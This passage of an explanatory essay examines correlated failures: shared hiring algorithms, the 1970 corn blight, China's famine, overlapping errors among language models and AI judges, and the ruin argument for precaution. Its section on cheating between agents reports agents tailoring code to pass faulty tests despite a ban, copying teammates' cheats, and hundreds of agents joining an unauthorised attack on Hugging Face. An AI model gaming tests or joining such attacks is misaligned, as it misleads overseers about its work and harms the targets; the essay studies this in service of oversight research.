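H is highest for the most accurate systems, partly because the expected rate in the denominator is tiny. The last column is easier to interpret. It shows that when the best system fails a user, there is often about an even chance that both alternatives will fail that user too.

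Improving one system did little for these users. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 78 errors on WAIMAI that both its rivals also made, but it made 78 new errors of the same kind. Across all the improvements in the study, cases that every other system got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors available to correct but only 10 per cent of the corrections.

Systems may fail together because some inputs are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of software failures. For that alone to explain the results, about a quarter of the examples would have to be around three and a half times as hard as average, and Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling a sample of the faces that all three systems got wrong. Human experts' errors can also coincide. On 656 images of skin conditions, shared failures exceeded chance by more for two dermatologists than for two AI models.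 However, the models' shared failures exceeded chance by the most on dark skin, while the dermatologists' showed no significant difference by skin tone.

Shared components explain part of the pattern. In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch had more similar failures than models built on a shared foundation model, possibly because the foundation model had learned from much broader data.

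The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that used the same company, pymetrics, to screen applicants. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each position compared their play with that of current employees. The algorithms turned down 42 per cent of applications on average. If the decisions were independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four positions would be turned down for all of them, as would about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied for ten. The actual figures were 10 per cent and 4 per cent. The excess remained after the researchers allowed for differences in how selective the positions were.

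Much of the correlation probably comes from a shared input. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in every application for most of a year. Still, when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Applicants would need to try about 25 positions to bring their risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

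For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections by every firm were about as common as they would be if the firms decided independently. This is weaker evidence than it seems that human recruiters disagree more than algorithms do, because the economists had made the applicants about equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every firm to reject.

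### When a shared algorithm helps applicants

If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm can't change how many people go without a job. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) builds on this point with a model of many firms and applicants. Every firm wants the most able applicants but has only an imperfect estimate of their ability. Applicants differ in which firms they prefer.

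If the firms judge separately, an applicant has many chances to impress someone, and the ablest almost always succeed somewhere. With enough firms, nearly all the jobs go to the best people, even though each firm judges poorly. This assumes that wildly wrong estimates are rare. If they are common enough, hiring approaches a lottery. If the firms share an algorithm, an able applicant who gets a low score gets it everywhere, but anyone who scores well gets offers from every firm and can take the job they like best. Firms therefore do worse with a shared algorithm, while applicants on average get jobs they prefer.

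A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of applying widely. When colleges judge applicants separately, each extra application costs money but gives the student another chance to get lucky. Among users of a common US application form in 2021–22, students who applied to 15 or more colleges were two and a half times as likely as others to have attended a private school.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that exclusion is a weak objection to shared algorithms because the number of jobs is fixed. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can still end up jobless if each firm has a different favourite. Their argument is a good one for jobs and college places, where rejecting one person leaves a place for another. It doesn't apply to speech recognition or medical diagnosis, where nobody gains when every system fails the same person. It also doesn't settle who is excluded, and Peng and Garg say that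 their results leave open whether a shared algorithm would spread racial or social bias.

One algorithm can also combine many separate judgements. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that firms hired best when they all used the average of their separate estimates, slightly less well when each used its own, and worst when they all relied on a single estimate. So a shared rule doesn't have to waste information, but someone has to keep producing the separate estimates, which is expensive.

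### The corn blight of 1970

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two varieties, so seed companies must stop one variety from fertilising itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which produce pollen. In the 1960s companies switched to plants with "Texas cytoplasm", a type of cell material outside the nucleus that kept them from producing fertile pollen. This saved a great deal of labour, and by 1970 nearly all US hybrid corn of this kind had Texas cytoplasm, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*.

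A new strain of a previously minor fungus was especially damaging to these plants. According to Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017), it reached the Corn Belt in 1969 and destroyed 15 per cent of the crop the next year, at a cost of $1 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at 16 per cent, and AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* puts it at 25 per cent.

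The hybrids' weakness was in the cytoplasm they shared, so counting brands, or even genetic lines, would not have revealed the risk. A farmer comparing seed catalogues would have seen plenty of choice. In the spring of 1970, before the epidemic, the plant scientist Art Hooker had noted that the hybrids came from many different inbred lines and so varied genetically, but this variation was in the nuclear genes.

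No authority had ordered the companies to use the Texas type. Each adopted it for the same good reason, and for each the extra risk of a national epidemic was small compared with the savings. Unlike in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the shared choice worked well until a shock arrived. The damage lasted only one year because breeders could return to seed that needed detasselling by hand. That seed performed less well, but it prevented a much larger loss in 1971.

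### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

The famine that followed the start of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming, killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that a shortage of food can't explain it. The paper estimates that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to survive. Death rates were also higher in provinces that produced more grain per person.

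The economists blame the central government's rule for collecting grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance, based on its past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. Because communication was poor and politics tense, they couldn't easily change the quotas when a harvest fell short.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule can starve people on the best farmland. Suppose the government wants to leave everyone 200 kilograms of grain a year. It expects 500 kilograms per person from a rich region and 250 from a poor one of the same population, so it sets quotas of 300 and 50. Both harvests then fall a quarter short of expectations. The rich region grows 375 kilograms per person and keeps 75, while the poor region grows 187.5 and keeps 137.5. The economists estimate that survival takes about 82 kilograms a year, so people in the rich region starve.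 If the government had collected the same total but adjusted the quotas to the actual harvest, both regions could have kept about 106 kilograms per person and everyone could have lived.

Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. This rough estimate leaves room for other causes, including the zeal of some provincial leaders. Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so the economists also estimated harvests from weather and soil conditions, and used the number of survivors in the 1990 census to check where the famine had been worst. They found the same pattern with these measures.

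The rule had the same flaw in every region, but the harm it did depended on how far the local harvest fell below the official target. The government had also removed the protections that might have kept the losses small. It had banned private grain stores and food markets and stopped peasants from moving away, so villagers who ran out of food had no other way to get it.

### Central and local policy

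If local officials had been free to set quotas after seeing the harvest, they could have corrected the central government's error in their own areas. Some would have made their own errors, but neighbouring areas could have noticed and helped. From the summer of 1960 the government restored some local freedom. Households could again store food and grow sweet potatoes for themselves, and officials sometimes ignored illegal trade in food, all of which saved lives.

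Local control has limits, though. Local leaders had exaggerated their harvests, and the central government blamed them for its excessive demands. A region also needs grain from elsewhere when its harvest fails, however well it governs itself. The famine ended in 1961, when the central government drew on national reserves to send large amounts of grain to the countryside and China began to import more grain than it exported. Central control, which had spread the error, also made relief on that scale possible.

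A single national policy can fail everywhere at once, like the flood defences that all ten regions built by the same method. Local policies that fail independently will almost never all fail together, but the chance that at least one fails is higher. Local policies are therefore safer if the other provinces can rescue one that fails, while a single policy is safer if one failure harms everyone, as when a province with lax quarantine lets a disease spread to the rest. Varied policies also show which ones work, while a national policy leaves nothing to compare it with. But provinces have to actually choose different policies, and they may not do so even when they are free to, just as the seed companies of 1970 all made the same choice.

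Some rules are valuable only because everyone follows them. It hardly matters whether a country drives on the left or the right, but letting each town decide would be disastrous. A common rule can also be easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

Whether inspectors find possible discrimination can depend on whether they examine positions together or separately. Across all positions, the pymetrics algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual US test for possible discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues applied the test to each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications.

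## How far AI systems fail together

Companies now use AI models to screen job applicants, write software and check the work of other AI models. Using several models is safer than using one only if they make different mistakes. Hundreds of models have answered the same test questions, so researchers can measure how often their errors coincide, much as Knight and Leveson did with 27 programs.

AI systems might make the same mistake because they are copies of one model, or because their developers used similar methods or much of the same training text. Some questions are also so hard that nearly every model gets them wrong.

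Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Their answers can still differ, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Suppose a model is always wrong on 8 per cent of questions and wrong half the time on another 4 per cent, for an overall error rate of 10 per cent. If a user puts each question to ten copies, all ten will be wrong on 8.004 per cent of questions. Comparing the copies' answers therefore reveals nearly all of the random errors but none of the consistent ones.

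Agreement between copies is also poor evidence that they are right. If two reviewers each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they are right about 99 per cent of the time when they agree. Copies that always agree are right only 90 per cent of the time. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, warns that people who monitor a system of copies can easily mistake a shared failure for confirmation.

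### Shared wrong answers

Different models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice test results from two public leaderboards to count how often pairs of models picked the same wrong answer. They included only questions that both models got wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
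|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, across 1,800 pairings. They compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65.

Two models from the same company were about 7 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer on Hugging Face, and about 2 points more likely on HELM. Yet one of the most similar pairs, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, came from different companies. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

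More accurate models also had more similar errors. On HELM, the researchers' estimates imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is 74 per cent. Such models are wrong less often, so they may still fail together on fewer questions. But when one of them is wrong, the other is a less useful check than you would expect of a model from a different company.

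Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure builds on a simpler one that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If they match on 91 per cent, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between independence and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared only models from different developers within each band of accuracy, so copying within a company can't explain the trend.

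The trend may not hold for every kind of question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common sense. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in each of the five pairs with the least similar failures.

### AI judges

People can't check every answer a model gives, so developers often use one model to grade another. A grading model without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it is likely to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

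Suppose a judge model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. The model it is grading gets 70 right, including 65 that the judge also gets right. The judge accepts those 65 and wrongly rejects the other 5. Both models are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of these, the judge accepts 9 mistakes, and the model scores 74 instead of 70. If they gave the same wrong answer to only a third of them, the judge would accept 5 mistakes, which would offset the 5 correct answers it rejected, and the model would score 70.

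The same judge would underrate a better model. If the model gets 90 questions right and the judge gets 77 of those right too, the judge rejects the other 13 correct answers. It also accepts about 4 mistakes, so the model scores 81. When Kim and colleagues used real models' answers as the answer key, judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

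Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

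Similarity also limits how much one model can teach another. Goel and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalisation, one of the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai examined, with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Training on a weaker model's answers raised the stronger model's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gain tended to be larger when the two models made different mistakes before this training.

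### Simulated hiring

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm ranks the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from the 20 in the study, about 20 per cent got no interview, roughly the same share as if five or six firms had ranked at random. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview however many firms there were.

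These figures, like the measures of exclusion in the previous section, don't separate unfair rejections from deserved ones. All the simulated firms were filling the same kind of job, so even excellent recruiters would have rejected some of the same people, whereas random ranking ignores merit. The gap between 0.3 and 20 per cent therefore includes some shared good judgement as well as shared error.

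The results changed when the number of jobs was fixed. With 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job, applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a single model, as Peng and Garg had predicted. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work, compared with about seven times as likely if firms ranked at random. Firms hired best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

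### Similar answers to open questions

Most of what people ask AI models has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users' conversations and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

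Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so they can't show whether AI models are more alike than people are.

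Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80 per cent of the answers, but the models also produced 36 other comparisons, including a sculptor and a pickpocket. Changing the wording of the request reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests users can get some diversity without waiting for developers to train models differently.

### Choosing models that differ

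Two models using the same metaphor does no harm by itself, but it could be a sign that they will also make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this with 38 models from 20 providers in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compared the models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, then checked which pairs shared wrong answers on ten unrelated families of tests in subjects such as mathematics and science. Among equally accurate models, pairs whose open-ended answers differed more in meaning did not share noticeably fewer wrong answers.

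A measure based on file compression worked better. Compression software saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

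If two answers compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,400 bytes together, the distance is 0.4. It is close to 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts with no shared patterns. Tieman and Markou then used scrambled copies of the answers to remove the part of the distance that came only from the answers' length and mix of characters.

Pairs of AI systems that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers in all ten families of tests, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when they measured meaning with better software.

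To find out how much this could help in practice, Tieman and Markou considered every group of five models, about half a million groups. They picked the 200 most diverse and compared them with equally accurate groups. With majority voting, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer won a majority.

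Choosing models this way removed about a tenth of the wrong answers without better models. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain was small partly because existing models aren't very diverse. Requiring four of the five to agree didn't increase the benefit, because the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered.

### Hard questions or shared flaws

Models could share many wrong answers without sharing any particular flaw, because some questions are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), an August working paper that lists a bot as co-author, examined 395 models' answers to 27,842 questions. The median agreement on the CAPA scale was 0.498, but after adjustment for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, close to zero. A new test of ten models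 on 1,500 fresh questions found a small positive correlation between models from different families. The larger analysis covered only 4 per cent of possible pairs, because most pairs had answered too few of the same questions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, provide stronger evidence. They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, and Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers. They borrowed a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance that model j answers question i correctly as

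$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. The method assumes that models err independently once ability and difficulty are accounted for, so any remaining correlation suggests that they share something else. The models looked strongly correlated when Jo and colleagues ignored difficulty, but including it shrank the correlations sharply and made some slightly negative.

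But the adjustment can hide real similarity. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for AI models, so the method infers difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, because the method treated any question they all missed as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right.

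Jo and colleagues saw the same effect in 40 programs of one type that they had trained on the same data to predict people's incomes. The programs looked independent until the researchers added other types for comparison. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. Analysts therefore can't determine from statistics alone how much similarity is due to the difficulty of the questions, because they first have to decide what should count as difficulty.

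Jo and colleagues conclude that some real similarity exists among the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, because the models' clusters matched their makers and families better than their skills. They couldn't tell whether the models on HELM were independent or all so alike that the method couldn't detect the similarity.

Goel and colleagues had reported that question difficulty was not an important reason why more accurate models agree more, since models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Zinner and Jo and colleagues later asked how much of the overall agreement could be explained by difficulty. These are different questions, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

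Even if question difficulty explained all of the models' shared errors, backups would still fail together. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and each of five models gets hard questions wrong 90 per cent of the time and other questions wrong about 1 per cent of the time. Each model is then wrong on about 10 per cent of questions, and the models' errors are independent once difficulty is accounted for. Yet all five are wrong on 5.9 per cent of questions, compared with 0.001 per cent if every question were equally hard. A hospital that used the five models to check diagnoses would miss hard cases whatever the reason for the agreement.

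The right fix depends on why the models fail together. A model from another family may correctly answer a question that is hard for only one family. If the question is hard for all families, adding models helps little, and the hospital needs a different kind of check, such as a laboratory test or a specialist.

Models can also fail together because they receive the same faulty information. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), a September follow-up, eight AI services had to find and repair errors in 1,677 tasks. Either all eight received the same version of an error, or each received a version drawn at random. The average failure rate barely changed, from 59.2 per cent with random versions to 59.9 per cent with the same one, but the share of tasks on which all eight failed rose from 4.6 to 7.0 per cent. If the services had failed independently, that share would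 have been at most 1.7 per cent in either case. The result is tentative because it did not meet the study's own criteria for confirming an effect.

### AI forecasts and human forecasters

If people rely on AI models that share errors, they may start to make the same errors themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of voters, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

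That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, errors can be correlated even without a shared bias. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If those figures measure error in the same way, they suggest that the models are more alike than people are.

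To test whether the models had influenced human forecasters, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Over those months the human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, as they would have anyway when news arrived. After he adjusted for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the human and model forecasts was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

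This is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The models Spiro used also weren't available in early 2023, so the forecasters could not have consulted them. And Metaculus users had little reason to follow AI forecasts, since their own were much more accurate. People with less experience of forecasting might rely on AI more.

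### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work together can fail together because they are alike or because they influence one another. If a hundred agents cheat on a task, each might have cheated alone, or one might have started and the others copied it. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face (Basu, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*). Both explanations are possible in this case, and according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it is not yet clear how strongly the agents influenced one another.

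In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated the two explanations in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Four fifths of the agents ran the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

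Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work and varied what it contained. These results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
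| A cheat with no mention of acceptance | 64% |
| The same, with an honest teammate's warning | 21% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The agents had the same weights and the same ban on cheating in every row, so the differences must come from what they saw. Their similarity still made the influence more dangerous. If one agent was willing to copy a cheat, nearly all of them would, so a single example could affect a whole team.

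In new teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated; without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams did. Every agent in a team read the sentence, so it was a common cause, and the copying that followed was a cascade.

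Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the next round and 30 per cent three rounds later, an increase of about 40 per cent per round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the table, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent of agents cheated after three rounds.

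In the networks, the cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which none of 3,055 agents cheated. It lasted longer when an agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no cheat on the first. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

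Not every model copied its teammates' cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. In a mixed team, agents like this would lower R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, because they wouldn't pass the cheat on. But a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. His own experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't measure how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

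## When the loss would be final

Ruin is a loss that makes it impossible to start again, as when a gambler loses everything or a species dies out. When AI agents cheat on a programming task, by contrast, the people running them can delete the code and try again.

Small risks of ruin build up over time because a system has to survive every one of them. If the chance of ruin is p each year, the chance of ruin within n years is

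$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent sounds negligible, but over a thousand years it comes to about 63 per cent.

| Yearly chance | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.33% | 9% | 28% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

The figure of 0.33 per cent was the US Army Corps of Engineers' estimate of New Orleans's yearly risk of a great flood, as the American judge Richard Posner (2008) notes in *Public policy towards catastrophe*. That meant a chance of almost 10 per cent over thirty years. The flood came in 2005, and it was a disaster but not ruin, because the city rebuilt.

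The table assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent and was 1 per cent smaller each year than the year before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed about 10 per cent, however many years passed. Ruin becomes almost certain eventually if the yearly risk stays the same or shrinks too slowly.

### One player and many players

In a hypothetical game, players stake all their money every round. They have a 90 per cent chance of increasing it by 50 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything for good. If a thousand people start with $100 each, after 20 rounds about 122 have $333,000 each and the other 878 have nothing. The average is about $40,000 per person, so the game looks excellent by that measure.

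The game looks very different to one person who plans to keep playing. After 100 rounds, the expected winnings are about $1,000 trillion, but the player has only a one-in-38,000 chance of having any money left. The average includes the winnings of a few very lucky people, which the others can't collect.

A more cautious player stakes only a tenth of her money each round. She gains 5 per cent when she wins and loses 10 per cent when she doesn't, so a losing round never takes all her money. After 100 rounds with the usual share of wins, she has about $2,800.

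Suppose a country has a thousand villages, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any given year. If the villages' risks are independent, the country resembles the thousand players. It loses about one village a year, and the others can help to rebuild it. If a single cause would destroy all the villages together, the country resembles one player. It loses nothing in most years, but it has a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed within a thousand years.

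### The argument from ruin

Under the precautionary principle, people shouldn't wait for proof of harm before acting to prevent it. The principle's wording varies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, which applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for cost-effective measures. A version from the 1998 Wingspread conference covers any threat of harm to health or the environment.

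*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) proposes a narrower and much stricter version of the principle. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and the philosopher Rupert Read wrote it with Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm and to keep the precautionary principle for threats of ruin.

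They begin with the premise that some harms can spread through a whole system without meeting a barrier. They argue that analysts can often recognise such a harm from how the system's parts are connected, even if they can't predict exactly what will go wrong.

A clean safety record is little reassurance against these harms. A technology with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing ruin would have a 95 per cent chance of not causing it in the first fifty years. People usually learn from a disaster and prepare for the next one, but nobody can do that after ruin.

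Their next premise is that no gain can offset ruin. They measure harm by how bad it is and how long it lasts, so they count permanent harm as infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinite, while every possible benefit is finite.

They conclude that whoever wants to impose the risk must show with "scientific near-certainty" that the action is safe, and that critics don't have to show it is dangerous.

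### Thin and fat tails

Taleb and colleagues use the shape of a probability distribution to decide which harms belong in this class. In a thin-tailed distribution, no single event makes much difference to the total. Heart attacks are thin-tailed, because one day will practically never account for 99 per cent of a year's cases. In a fat-tailed distribution, one event can outweigh all the others together. Wealth is fat-tailed, because one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined.

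If two people's heights add up to four metres, both are probably about two metres tall. If two people own $2 billion between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. The formal definition in Taleb and colleagues' appendix expresses the same idea. Two independent losses with the same distribution, X₁ and X₂, are fat-tailed if

$$\frac{P(X_1+X_2>x)}{P(X_1>x)} \to 2$$

as x grows. The total is then extreme only about as often as one loss or the other is extreme by itself. For a thin-tailed exponential distribution with an average of 1, the ratio is already 21 when x is 20, because most totals that large come from two fairly large losses.

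When many local events are independent, their total has thin tails. Links between places let one event set off others, which fattens the tails. Taleb and colleagues argue that oceans, deserts and mountains have long kept most natural shocks local, and that trade and travel now carry diseases, invasive species and financial crises across them. Fat tails alone don't justify the precautionary principle, however:

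| | Local harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle |

### Nuclear power and modified crops

Taleb and colleagues don't apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power as long as there isn't too much of it. Engineers have studied its dangers extensively, and a meltdown, though terrible, harms a region and not the whole planet, so a government can weigh its harms against its benefits. The group would change its view if nuclear power grew so much that its threats were no longer local. It also worries about waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Taleb discloses that a US nuclear industry association paid him to lecture on risk in 2011.

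In the group's view, genetically modified (GM) crops fall "squarely" under the principle because they reproduce. They can cross with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the genes. They also reach almost everyone's food. In 2014, almost 90 per cent of US corn and 94 per cent of US soybeans were GM, and corn goes into syrup, oil and starch as well as cereals.

Farmers have altered crops by selective breeding for thousands of years. Taleb and colleagues think this is safer than genetic engineering because breeders make small changes and try them locally, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads. Genetic engineers can make a large change in one step, and companies can then sell the result worldwide.

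### Does the rule forbid everything?

Any action could conceivably lead to disaster, so a rule against every chance of ruin seems to forbid crossing the road. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects strong versions of the principle because every option carries risks, including doing nothing, and a rule that forbids them all "leads in no direction at all".

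Taleb and colleagues answer the objection about crossing the road. A pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment may die, but the mistake doesn't make other pedestrians do the same, and anyone who sees it will probably take more care. Road deaths are thin-tailed, as their steady yearly total suggests. They also consider whether scratching your nose might end life on Earth through a long chain of effects. Life has survived trillions of small changes in nature, so they treat the chance as practically zero.

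These replies work for everyday life, but they don't fit well with the rest of the argument. If ruin is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance is infinitely bad, and trillions of harmless events can't prove that the chance is zero. Taleb and colleagues write that mere uncertainty about whether a probability is zero leads to infinities. To allow ordinary acts like scratching one's nose, they need a threshold below which a chance doesn't count, and people can reasonably disagree about where to set it.

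Life's long survival on Earth is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Observers can exist only on a planet where life has survived, so they would find a record of survival even if life had died out on most of the planets where it arose.

### When caution is dangerous too

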